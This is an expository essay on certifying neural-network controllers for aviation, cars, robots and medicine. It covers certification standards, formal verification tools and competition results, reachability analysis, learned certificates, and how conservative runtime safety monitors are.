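Interpretability research tries to work out what the parts of a trained network compute, and it could in principle restore the trace from requirements to implementation. If engineers showed that some units estimate the distance to the nearest obstacle, others compute the stopping distance, and the rest compare the two, they could connect each group to a requirement, as they do with the functions of an ordinary program.

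The explanation would have to be nearly complete to support a strong safety claim. If it accounted for 99% of braking decisions, the network might still do anything in the remaining 1%. Current techniques offer much less. A heatmap, for example, highlights the pixels that most influenced one output, which helps an engineer investigate a mistake but sets no limit on what the network will do with the next image. Other techniques extract readable rules from a network. Engineers could replace the network with these rules if the two matched exactly, but if the match is only approximate, the dangerous behaviour may occur in the cases where they differ. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's guidance accepts that full insight into a model may be unattainable and expects additional safety measures in such cases.

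Partial specifications are a stronger reply because some already exist. For the braking network, engineers could require that a closer obstacle never makes the network brake less. This would catch a network that had learned to brake for distant obstacles and ignore near ones. But the network that ignores speed would satisfy the requirement and still cause a crash, so a partial specification rules out only some failures.

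EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace jointly tested this approach on a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. They used formal methods to help check whether the estimates were stable and whether the network behaved as intended. The estimates are used for maintenance on the ground, where a mistake is less urgent than in flight.

Some networks even have a complete specification. Collins also built a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, to replace an algorithm that needed too much computation. Engineers can compare such a network with the original algorithm on any input. The fourth premise is therefore true of many perception tasks but not of all learned components. Even when a specification exists, a proof that the network meets it has to be about the weights, so analyzing the inference code alone cannot provide that proof.

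### Certification rules for conventional and learned software

DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011, sorts software by the worst consequence of its failure. Level A covers failures that could destroy the aircraft, and level E covers failures with no effect on safety. Level A software must meet 71 objectives, and level D software must meet 26. Most of these objectives concern the links between requirements, code and tests, so they rely on people having written the detailed requirements.

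A supplement, DO-333, lets formal proof replace some of the reviews and tests. The developer must use a notation with a precise mathematical meaning and justify the method's soundness and every assumption. When a proof replaces a test, there is no test run in which to measure which lines were executed, so the developer must show in other ways that the requirements are complete and that no code lies outside them. Some testing on the real hardware is still compulsory. A braking monitor and a network's inference code could both benefit from this approach, but the network's weights would have no detailed requirements to be proved against.

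SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to fill this gap. Its standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324, adds a separate development process for the learned component, covering the data, the training and the checks on the finished model. Existing standards still apply to the code and hardware that run the model. Developers must also show that the model keeps its performance when they move it to the aircraft's computer. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that developers can show this only after integrating the model with the surrounding system or software.

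The standard is behind schedule. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE now lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026 and expects the supporting material in mid-2027.

SAE International and EUROCAE restrict the standard's first issue to networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and to functions no more critical than level C. Developers cannot use it if the safety assessment assigns a higher level, so a network whose failure could destroy an aircraft will still have no agreed route to approval on its own evidence.

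The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started from individual applications instead. It agreed with Collins on how to show that the cruising-altitude network complies with existing rules. The function is only level D, because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Bezzecchi and colleagues also report that the FAA is concerned that the draft standard emphasizes how developers build a model. The agency would prefer measurements of the deployed model, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. The concern is partly justified, because a careful process can still produce a network that ignores speed. But measurements on samples have the same limits as other testing, so they are unlikely to justify level A either.

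EASA is writing general rules first and will apply them to particular areas of aviation in a second proposal. It published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly to meet the European Union's AI Act. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the comment period closed in March and that by September EASA had not yet published its responses.

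EASA's guidance has moved ahead of its rules. In June 2026, EASA released a draft of its latest concept paper (EASA, 2026), with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and advanced automation, in which no person need be present. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that EASA is more cautious about actual approvals and initially excludes learned components at levels A and B. They add that EASA does not lower a learned component's level merely because it is part of a larger system. Adding a monitor, as ASTM F3269 allows, may therefore not be enough to bring a critical network within EASA's limit.

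Developers also have to work out how to meet the objectives. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines yet specify which tools and methods to use. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledges that requirements may not describe learned behaviour as fully as they describe conventional systems.

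Outside aviation, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on using AI in safety-related equipment, in January 2024. It divides AI technology into three classes. Class I technology can meet existing safety standards. Class II cannot fully meet them, but other methods can compensate. For class III, no such methods are known. Because a technical report cannot set requirements, ISO and IEC began work on a successor that can, TS 22440, which was still a draft in 2025.

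TR 5469 also classifies how a system uses AI. A neural controller under a conventional braking monitor could fall into a category for AI that is not part of the safety function but can affect how often that function has to act. The controller's quality still matters to the safety case, because a network that outputs dangerous commands more often gives a faulty monitor more chances to fail.

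## What can be proved about a neural network

The two one-unit braking networks run on the same inference code, so analysing that code cannot show which of them would crash the car. *Neural-network verification* also analyses the weights, to determine whether the output satisfies a given condition for every input in a given region. A verifier, the tool that attempts this, may produce a proof, find a *counterexample* (an input in the region whose output breaks the condition), or run out of time without a result.

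The first braking network computes max(0, 4v − d) and the second max(0, 50 − d), and the car brakes fully whenever the output is above zero. With guaranteed braking of 5 metres per second squared, a car at 25 metres per second needs 62.5 metres to stop, and a faster car needs more. Both networks should therefore brake at every speed v from 25 to 30 metres per second and every distance d from 0 to 62 metres. The smallest value of 4v − d in this region is 38, at v = 25 and d = 62, so the first network always brakes there. The second fails at v = 25 and d = 55, where its output is zero.

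Asking the same question at higher speeds reveals a fault in the first network. At 45 metres per second the car needs 202.5 metres to stop, but with an obstacle 190 metres ahead the network computes max(0, 180 − 190) = 0, so the car drives on.

### Interval bounds and splitting

For a larger network, a verifier computes bounds on each unit and carries them from layer to layer. Intervals are the simplest choice, as in the abstract interpretation of ordinary programs. Write ReLU(x), short for "rectified linear unit", for max(0, x), and consider

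y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x in [−1, 1].

If x is positive, y equals x, and if x is negative, y equals −x, so the true range of y is [0, 1]. Interval analysis bounds each term by [0, 1] and adds the bounds to get [0, 2], because it does not track that the terms are never positive together. The network meets a specification that y stay below 1.5, but these bounds cannot prove it.

Splitting the region at x = 0 recovers the true range. For x in [0, 1], the first term equals x and the second is zero, so y is in [0, 1]. For x in [−1, 0], the first term is zero and the second equals −x, so y is again in [0, 1].

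### Why the worst case is hard

A ReLU unit computes one linear function when its input is negative and another when it is positive. Once the sign of every unit's input is fixed, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. A unit is undecided if its input can take either sign within the region, and k undecided units allow up to 2ᵏ combinations of signs. Thirty undecided units allow up to about a billion, and 300 allow up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

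Many combinations never occur. The two undecided units in the example give four combinations, but x and −x cannot both be positive. A good verifier rules out large groups of combinations together, though no known method does this quickly for every network. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is *NP-complete*. This means a counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network on it, but finding one can be as hard as any other search problem whose solutions are quick to check.

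The standard example of such a problem is 3-SAT. It asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "p or not q or r". Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe test networks that encode 3-SAT problems in a single hidden layer. A construction of the same size works like this:

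1. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false.
2. For each input x, two units compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1). This is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so requiring the total over all inputs to be at most zero forces each input to be exactly 0 or 1.
3. For each clause, one unit outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For "p or not q or r", that unit computes ReLU(q − p − r).
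4. An input that meets the requirement in step 2 and makes every clause unit output zero is a solution to the 3-SAT problem.

A verifier that could always quickly determine whether any input makes a network violate a given property could also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly. Networks trained for a practical task are usually easier to verify than the worst case, but nobody can tell in advance how long a particular one will take.

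### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

The first well-known success came from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that tells unmanned aircraft which way to turn. An early prototype replaced a large table of advice with 45 small networks, each with 300 units in six layers. Each network takes five numbers about the two aircraft and scores five possible instructions, and the system follows the instruction with the lowest score. Engineers wrote ten properties the networks should have. One is that "clear of conflict" must not get the lowest score when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

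Katz and colleagues checked these properties with a tool called Reluplex, which extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear constraints that is unrelated to the Simplex architecture. Reluplex first treats the input and output of each ReLU unit as unrelated variables and searches for values that satisfy the weighted sums and violate the property. If it finds some, it checks whether each unit's output equals max(0, input) and adjusts the values where it does not. It splits a unit into a positive and a negative case only if the unit keeps needing adjustment. If no consistent values exist, the property holds. Checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition gave verifiers 116 seconds for each of the same 186 checks.

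### Linear bounds in α,β-CROWN

The leading verifier today, α,β-CROWN, replaces intervals with linear bounds. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that it encloses each network operation between two linear functions of the input. For x in [−1, 1], ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (−x + 1)/2. The x terms cancel when these bounds are added, so y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is at most 1. The verifier finds this exact upper limit without splitting anything.

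For any α and α′ between 0 and 1, the line αx lies on or below ReLU(x) and the line −α′x lies on or below ReLU(−x), so their sum is a lower limit on y. With α = 1 and α′ = 0, the sum is x, which shows only that y ≥ −1. With α = α′, the lines cancel and give y ≥ 0. The "α" in the tool's name refers to a search for the slopes that give the tightest bounds.

The bounds for a deep network are still somewhat loose. At x = 0, for example, the upper line for ReLU(x) is at 0.5 while the unit's true output is 0, and later layers can magnify such gaps. If the bounds are inconclusive, the tool splits the region or an undecided unit and tries each part again. The lines fit better as the parts get smaller. This method is called *branch and bound*, and the "β" refers to how the tool incorporates each split into its bounds. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of parts at once, which older methods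 based on general-purpose solvers mostly cannot do.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

Thirteen tools entered the 2026 competition. Its main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The networks ranged from about 100 weights to 138 million. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 problems, or 94%, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the programming agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

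The 94% figure is little evidence about large networks. Nearly a third of the problems concern two sentence classifiers with about 4,000 weights each, while only 18 concern the 138-million-weight network. Those 18 range from changing a single pixel to slightly changing all 150,528 of the image's input values. The organisers also used simplified versions of some designs. Their vision transformers, which belong to the family of networks behind most current AI, have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 weights.

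Verifiers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues count 955 incorrect results from one tool, 94 from another and 58 from a third. Some of these were violations reported without a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one incorrect result and Vibecheck had none. The developer of the tool with 955 traced some of its errors to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Entrants lose 150 points for an incorrect result and earn 10 for a correct one, so they have good reason to be careful.

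The judges can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or the answer is known beforehand. Some test problems therefore contain deliberately hidden counterexamples, and the 3-SAT networks have known answers. Users of a neural-network verifier usually have to trust a large program, whereas Rocq and Lean rely on a small kernel. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

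### Local robustness, accuracy and safe behaviour

Most of the competition's image problems concern *local robustness*, which means that small changes to a particular input don't change the network's answer. For a photograph, a problem might cover every image in which each pixel value differs from the original by at most 2 on a scale of 255. In one set of indoor-robot problems, the camera moves by only about a hundredth of a millimetre.

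Proving local robustness does not establish *accuracy*, the share of test examples that the network gets right. A network that answers "clear road" to every image is perfectly robust but useless for detecting hazards. If a network misses a pedestrian in one photograph, a robustness proof for that photograph shows that it also misses the pedestrian in every slightly altered copy.

*Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved robustness. Ladner and colleagues report figures for networks trained to be easy to verify. One network, which sorts small images into ten classes, classifies 83.5% of test images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.0% for changes of up to 2 in 255. The verifier ran out of time on 6.6% of images, so the share that is both correct and robust could be as high as 72.6%. Another network, trained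 for changes of up to 8 in 255, classifies 57.2% correctly and has a certified accuracy of 35.5%.

A car must also be safe in a *closed loop*, where each network command changes the car's position, which changes the network's next input. For the braking car, this means no sequence of commands ends in a collision. Neither accuracy nor robustness establishes this. A network could be right on 99.9% of images and make all its mistakes on consecutive frames showing the same pedestrian.

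Proving properties of a network's individual outputs does not prove that the system is safe over time, as the ACAS Xu networks show. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022), Bak and Tran analysed the networks together with the motion of both aircraft. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate obedience to every instruction, ideal manoeuvres and an intruder that flies straight. They worked backwards from collisions to find the earlier states that could lead to them. To keep the search finite, they rounded the positions and speeds given to the network, making the rounding finer whenever the proof failed. They eventually found starting positions from which the original networks, without rounding, steer the aircraft into a collision. The ten properties that researchers had by then used as a standard test for years describe single pieces of advice rather than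 whole encounters.

### Reachability and growing error

To check a closed loop forwards, a tool starts with a box containing every possible initial state. It bounds the commands the network could give for any state in the box, uses a model of the machine to compute a new box containing every possible next state, and repeats. If no box contains an unsafe state, the machine is safe for that many steps.

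Errors in interval analysis can build up quickly. Suppose a car is within 1 metre of the centre of its lane, so its offset x is in [−1, 1], and in each step the network's command, −0.5x, moves it halfway back to the centre. The new offset is x − 0.5x, and after ten steps the car is within about a millimetre of the centre. Interval analysis treats the offset and the command as unrelated, so it adds [−1, 1] to [−0.5, 0.5] and gets [−1.5, 1.5]. The interval grows by half in every step and reaches about 58 metres to either side after ten steps.

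Linear bounds avoid this error because they keep x in both terms and simplify them to 0.5x. With a real network, each step still adds some looseness, and the next step starts from the enlarged box. If every step made the box 10% too wide and nothing shrank it, after 100 steps it would be almost 14,000 times its correct width. The shape of the set can add more looseness, since a square rotated by 45 degrees needs an upright box about 1.4 times as wide as the square.

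Bounding several steps together, or dividing the initial box into smaller ones, gives tighter results but takes more computation. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, put the practical limit for such methods at a few hundred units. In their tests, larger networks kept the machine closer to its intended path but produced larger computed sets. For a planner with three hidden layers of 256 units, the computed set grew without limit even though the actual paths stayed close together.

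This limit is compatible with competition results for networks with millions of weights because the tasks are different. An image problem involves one pass through the network and usually a very small region around one picture, while a closed-loop problem covers every state the machine might start in and involves a pass through the network at every step.

Nath and colleagues work around the limit by verifying only a small network. A large planner, which may be a vision-language model, proposes a path. A tracking controller with two hidden layers of eight units follows it, and the tool checks this controller together with the machine's motion while treating the path as fixed. For a simulated quadcopter with 12 state variables, checking 100 steps (five seconds of flight) took about 36 minutes, so the system has to prepare a library of verified paths in advance and choose among them during operation.

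*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) solves an equation for the set of states from which the worst possible disturbance could cause a failure, instead of passing boxes forward. Every state outside that set is safe for the chosen period. The method can also allow for a bounded error in the machine's estimate of its own state. When the controller is a neural network, the method still uses a verifier to bound the network's commands, which leaves some looseness in the result. The computation needed to solve the equation on a grid also grows very large as the number of state variables increases.

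Far fewer tools can verify closed loops than single networks. In the 2026 competition for neural-network control systems, four tools worked on 12 benchmark problems (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, 2026).

### Neural certificates

Step-by-step reachability covers only a limited time. A *certificate* is a function of the machine's state that reduces a claim about unlimited time to a condition on a single step, much as an invariant does for a program loop.

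A *Lyapunov function* V shows that a machine settles at a target state. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. If these conditions hold wherever V is below some limit c, a machine that starts in that region cannot leave it, because leaving would require V to rise. A *barrier function* shows that a machine stays safe. It is negative at every starting state and zero or above at every unsafe state, and no step takes it from negative to zero or above. For the braking car under the proved rule, the stopping margin with its sign reversed, v²/(2b) − d, is a barrier function.

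For complicated machines, researchers train a second network to act as the certificate V, often alongside the controller. A verifier can then check whether V(next state) − V(x) is below zero for every state x in the region. Li and colleagues combine the controller, the model of the machine and the certificate into one formula and use α,β-CROWN to bound it. If the verifier finds a counterexample, researchers can add that state to the training examples and train again. Close to the target, V and its change both approach zero, so the check needs a small tolerance there.

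The verification step is essential. Nath and colleagues tested a learned barrier function that was meant to correct unsafe commands, but its training had enforced the conditions only at sampled states. Only 46.4% of 1,000 simulated runs stayed safe.

Certificates have mostly been practical for machines with few state variables, though the range is growing. The nine control tasks in one set of competition problems have between two and six. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, trained a controller and a certificate for a quadrotor with ten state variables in under ten minutes. Their certificate shows that any two nearby paths draw closer together, so the machine recovers from small disturbances. Checking it directly would have required testing more than 10³⁰ extreme cases, but a known mathematical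 result reduced these to 1,024. The guarantee applies only while the paths stay inside the verified region, and the certificate alone does not prove that they do.

Whether a proof succeeds can depend on how the condition is written. In a small example from the same work, a quantity that must not be positive is written in two algebraically equal forms. The first gives the bounds [−5.75, 1.5] and the second gives [−5, 0]. Only the second proves the condition, since its upper bound is 0. The first gives looser bounds because it multiplies out terms that depend on one another.

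All these results apply to a model of the machine rather than the machine itself. In one competition problem, the model computes even the quadrotor's motion with a small network trained to approximate the real equations, so a proof about that motion covers only the approximation.

### Deriving the network's specification from a proved rule

The braking proof covers every controller that obeys a certain rule. Engineers can therefore prove once that the rule is safe, then use a verifier to check that a particular network obeys it. Teuber and colleagues developed a method called VerSAILLE that does this with rules proved in KeYmaera X, and they demonstrated it on airborne collision avoidance. VerSAILLE turns a proved rule into a specification for the network, and the rule's guarantee holds for unlimited time for any network that meets the specification.

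For a car with guaranteed braking of 5 metres per second squared, a maximum acceleration of 3 and a check every tenth of a second, the proved rule requires full braking whenever

d ≤ v²/10 + 0.16v + 0.024.

The specification requires the output of max(0, 4v − d) to be above zero at all such distances. The network meets it at every speed from 0.01 to 38 metres per second. It fails above about 38.4 metres per second, and also at a standstill with an obstacle less than 2.4 centimetres away, where the output is zero and the car could creep forward. If engineers limited the speed to 38 metres per second and corrected the behaviour at a standstill, a car controlled by the network would have the same guarantee as one under the monitor.

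*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) applies the same division of work to medicine. Its network chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if too much builds up in the blood. The network has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and its inputs are the drug's concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The specification requires that the current concentration plus the largest further rise the new dose could cause not exceed the safe limit.

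The team proved in Rocq that this condition on a single dose is enough to keep the concentration below the limit forever. The proof proceeds dose by dose and assumes that doses are far enough apart for the previous one to have passed its peak, so earlier doses are already wearing off when the network computes the next one. The remaining condition is linear in the network's inputs and output, and Marabou, a neural-network verifier, checked it for patients aged 18 to 89 weighing 50 to 100 kilograms.

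The result rules out overdoses in a simplified model that treats the body as a single container. It does not show that the treatment works, since a network that gave almost no drug would also pass. The team trained the network on simulated patients and did not evaluate how well it treats them. Rocq also accepts Marabou's result as an assumption without checking it, so a bug in Marabou could make the theorem's conclusion false for this network.

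### Verifying the last part of a robot foundation model

A *foundation model* is a large network trained on broad data such as text and images. Robots increasingly use these models to follow spoken or written instructions, but the models are far too large to verify as a whole. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) divide the robot's software so that a small network always makes the final decision.

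The large model turns images and instructions into a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1. A safety module with two layers of 32 units combines this list with readings from simple sensors, such as distances from a laser scanner, and chooses the action. A typical specification is that the robot must not move forward when an obstacle is close ahead. The module must satisfy this specification for every list the large model could send, so the proof does not depend on whether the large model processed the scene correctly.

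The verifier certified 99.4% of the module's possible inputs in a simple two-dimensional world, 78.9% and 91.2% in two versions of an indoor navigation task, and 82.7% outdoors. Every analysis took under an hour. On the remaining inputs, a runtime check replaces any unsafe action. With this check, none of the simulated robots broke a safety rule, and a physical robot had no collisions in 18 trials. Without it, the physical robot collided in 27.8% of trials.

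The certificates are statistical. The verifier is meant to give 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified region is unsafe. That percentage is a share of the region's volume, not of the robot's time. If the robot visited all inputs equally often, at most about 0.4% of its steps in the indoor task with 78.9% coverage could be unsafe. But a robot that often drives along walls might spend much of its time in the unsafe 0.5%. Corsi and colleagues' formula accounts for this by multiplying the bound by the highest concentration of visits anywhere, which engineers would have to estimate.

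The method cannot handle rules that depend on understanding a scene. The team's example is that a robot should not put a glass near the edge of a table, a rule that cannot be expressed in terms of laser distances.

### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its numbers, so it can violate a property that was proved. Suppose one unit adds 100,000,000 to its input x, the next subtracts the same amount, and the car brakes if the result is above zero. A verifier can prove that the car always brakes for x in [1, 3]. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sum is rounded to 100,000,000, so the result is zero and the car never brakes.

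Training is unlikely to produce such extreme numbers, though someone could build them in on purpose. In ordinary networks, rounding matters when the output is very close to the limit in the specification. The competition's organisers used to accept counterexamples that broke the rules by no more than a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and the judges could count both as correct.

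In 2026 the judges required a tool's counterexample input to lie exactly within the region, and they ran the network on it in one fixed software environment to check whether the output broke the property. If the output broke the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still earned full points, but the judges did not use the result to refute another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a borderline case could still come out differently on another computer.

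Engineers can keep a proof valid despite rounding errors by requiring a margin larger than the greatest possible error, for example by proving that the output is above 0.01 instead of above zero. They also need a bound on that error for the car's computer, which is easier to find if verified inference code fixes the order of the arithmetic. The verifier's own calculations can also contain rounding errors. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, is designed to account for them when it runs on an ordinary processor.

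### Statistical guarantees

Statistical methods estimate how often a network fails instead of proving that it never does. They need only the network's outputs, so they work for networks of any size. If a car completes N independent simulated journeys without a collision, engineers can be 95% confident that the collision rate is below about 3/N per journey. For a million journeys, that upper bound is about three collisions per million journeys.

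Simulation can easily miss rare failures. Nath and colleagues ran a million simulations of a small quadcopter passing an obstacle and found seven collisions. At that rate, 10,000 simulations would have had a 93% chance of producing none. Reachability analysis revealed the risk much sooner, because the computed set of reachable states overlapped the obstacle. The overlap could have been a false alarm, since the computed set is larger than the true one, but the seven collisions confirmed the risk.

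*Conformal prediction* is a widely used statistical method. Engineers record how far the machine strays from its predicted path in, for example, 1,000 trial runs, and find the distance that 99% of the runs stayed within. With a small correction for the number of trials, a new run will stay within that distance with 99% probability, provided that it takes place under the same conditions as the trials. Nath and colleagues point out that machines under feedback control often violate this condition, because each command changes the network's next input. Weather and traffic can violate it too, so a 99% figure from summer trials does not apply to icy roads.

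A formal proof does not depend on how often each situation occurs, because it covers every input in its region, including inputs that no trial would ever produce. But it requires an exact description of the region, and nobody has one for images of pedestrians. Statistical methods need only examples with correct answers. Their results can serve as the network's probability of failure on demand in Littlewood and Rushby's calculation, but they cannot support a claim that the network will never fail, which is the kind of claim the calculation needs for the monitor.

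## How much a verified monitor gives up compared with a neural controller

A proof can establish that a monitor never lets the car crash, but such a proof doesn't show how much useful driving the monitor prevents. A monitor that kept the car parked would meet the same requirement.

### Truly safe states and verified safe states

A state is *truly safe* if some way of controlling the machine from there avoids harm forever. Hobbs and colleagues call the set of all such states the viability kernel and describe it as the largest achievable safe set. Engineers prove safety for one particular backup controller, and the verified safe set from that proof lies inside the viability kernel as long as the proof's assumptions hold. The gap between the two sets consists of the truly safe states that the proof does not cover. A monitor intervenes unnecessarily if it rejects a command that would have led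 to a truly safe state. *Permissiveness* is the share of truly safe behaviour that a monitor allows.

Engineers can measure the gap with the proved braking rule. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle that it has no room to steer around. It can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared, and the monitor checks it every tenth of a second. If engineers assume braking of 5 metres per second squared, the monitor requires about 42.8 metres, of which 40 are for stopping and 2.8 are for whatever the car might do before the next check. If the road allows 8 metres per second squared, the same rule requires only about 27.5 metres. The monitor needs the extra 15 metres or so for its guarantee to hold even when the brakes are at their worst.

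On that road, the car's real stopping distance is 25 metres, so any greater distance is safe. Of the 75 safe metres between 25 and 100 metres, the monitor allows 57.2, a permissiveness of 76%. A monitor using the correct braking figure would reach 97%.

Such percentages depend heavily on what one counts. On an empty motorway the car rarely comes within 43 metres of anything, so the monitor barely affects performance, but in dense traffic it might intervene constantly. Hobbs and colleagues therefore list other measures alongside the size of the safe set, including how long the backup controller is active and how much the monitor changes the commands.

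### Four sources of the gap

Worst-case assumptions account for the 15 metres. *SOTER* (2018), a system for programming drones with monitors, also makes a worst-case assumption. Its battery monitor lands the drone when the remaining charge might not be enough to land from the greatest height the drone reaches, even if the drone is flying just above the ground. This wastes some charge but lets engineers compute the limit once, in advance.

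A simplified model can reduce performance even more. The braking rule treats every obstacle as stationary. If the car follows another at 20 metres per second with the customary two-second gap, it is 40 metres behind, so the monitor brakes although nothing is wrong. A better model would account for the distance the car in front needs to stop. If that distance is at least 25 metres, a gap of 17.8 metres is enough.

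A weak backup controller shrinks the verified safe set because the proof covers only what that controller can do. Braking fully to a stop from 20 metres per second takes 40 metres under the assumed conditions, while moving two metres sideways at 5 metres per second squared takes about 0.9 seconds, or 18 metres of road. A backup controller that could steer would therefore make many more states safe, but someone would have to prove that the next lane was empty.

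Hazards the monitor does not cover also limit what engineers can use the network for, although they do not cause unnecessary interventions. In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) worked out how a neural controller with a monitor could meet US military airworthiness criteria. They found that the monitor could support the criterion on eliminating hazardous events only for the hazards its constraints address. The braking monitor, for instance, does nothing to keep the car from drifting off the side of a bridge. Engineers would need other evidence about that hazard or would have to keep the car off bridges.

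### An argument that the gap is unavoidable

There is a simple argument for expecting a gap in any verified monitor:

1. High assurance needs a simple monitor, because people have to understand it and prove things about it.
2. A simple monitor uses a coarse model of the machine and its surroundings.
3. A coarse model has to err towards caution, because the guarantee must hold for every real situation that the model lumps together.

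Lin and colleagues' monitored racing car supports this argument. On an L-shaped track, their neural network followed the centre line closely and was never at risk of leaving the road, yet the verified monitor repeatedly raised alarms. Some came just after the car passed a waypoint, before the system had supplied the next one. Others came when the network corrected a large deviation gently. Lin and colleagues attribute the alarms to a simplified model that leaves out wheel slip and counter-steering. A richer model would have taken more work to verify, and loosening the monitor's tolerances would have required tedious trial and error.

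The same network drove off the road on two other tracks without a monitor, so the false alarms on the first track do not justify removing the monitor.

The claim that assurance needs simplicity is partly based on how much work proofs take. AI-written proofs have reduced that work, so engineers can now consider larger monitors. But every detail added to the model, such as how tyres grip on wet leaves, is another assumption that somebody has to check.

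### Computing the truly safe set in advance

A monitor with little code can still use a detailed model if engineers do the hard computation beforehand. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* finds the truly safe set for a given model by assigning a value V(s) to each state s. This value is the smallest safety margin the machine will ever have from then on, if it is controlled as well as possible. Let h(s) be the margin at the present moment, with a negative number meaning a failure. The value then satisfies an equation given in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026):

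V(s) = min{h(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a))},

where f(s, a) is the state that follows s under command a. The smallest margin is either the present one or the smallest one still to come after the best available command. If V(s) is negative, failure is inevitable.

A computer can solve the equation by starting with V = h and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Suppose a toy car moves along a row of squares, its speed is a whole number of squares per step, and it can change speed by at most one before each step. The margin h is the number of free squares ahead. For a car with speed 3 and d free squares:

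1. In the first pass, the best command is to slow to speed 2. The car moves two squares, so the value falls from d to d − 2.
2. The second pass also accounts for the next step, in which the car slows to speed 1 and moves one more square. The value falls to d − 3.
3. In the third pass the car stops, and the value stays at d − 3.

The car is therefore truly safe at speed 3 if it has at least three free squares. The computation also finds the best command in each state, so nobody has to design a backup controller, and the loss due to a weak one disappears. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) proves a related result for robots that follow a fixed motion rule. No correct certificate can allow a state that the computed set excludes.

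The set is the largest possible only for the model and assumptions that engineers supply. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) describes a version in which the computation is a game between the controller and a worst-case disturbance. If the engineers allow for any braking between 5 and 8 metres per second squared, the computation will assume 5, and the monitor will still require the extra 15 metres on a dry road.

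Computation time also grows steeply with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, a car described by distance and speed has 10,000 states. A spacecraft with three position and three velocity variables has 10¹² states. A computer handling a billion states a second could process them in about 17 minutes per pass. An aircraft model with 16 variables has 10³² states, and one pass would take the same computer around 3 × 10¹⁵ years.

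*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) gives this difficulty as the reason to learn an approximation of V. *CrossSafe* (2026) describes methods that do so with reinforcement learning. The monitor itself then contains a learned component, and an error in that component could make an unsafe state look safe. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) treats how to certify such a filter as a fundamental question. For large machines, engineers can therefore get either a proof or something close to the largest safe set, but at present they can seldom get both.

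### Checking the backup's plan at run time

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, avoid computing a safe set at all. Their monitor checks one plan from the machine's present state, and nobody has to verify the backup controller beforehand. For the braking car, a cycle would go like this:

1. The neural controller proposes a command, such as holding the present speed.
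2. The backup controller, which may itself be a neural network, produces a plan that begins with this command and ends in a state that is safe forever. Here the plan might be to hold the speed for a tenth of a second and then brake to a standstill.
3. The monitor simulates the plan. If the car stays safe throughout, the monitor stores the plan and the car carries out its first command.
4. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the monitor discards it, and the car carries out the next command of the plan already in store.

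The car starts with a safe plan, and the monitor replaces it only with another safe plan, so the car always has a safe plan to follow, even if both controllers are faulty. Engineers still have to trust the monitor and its model of the car, but the model can be detailed, because simulating one plan is much easier than analysing every state.

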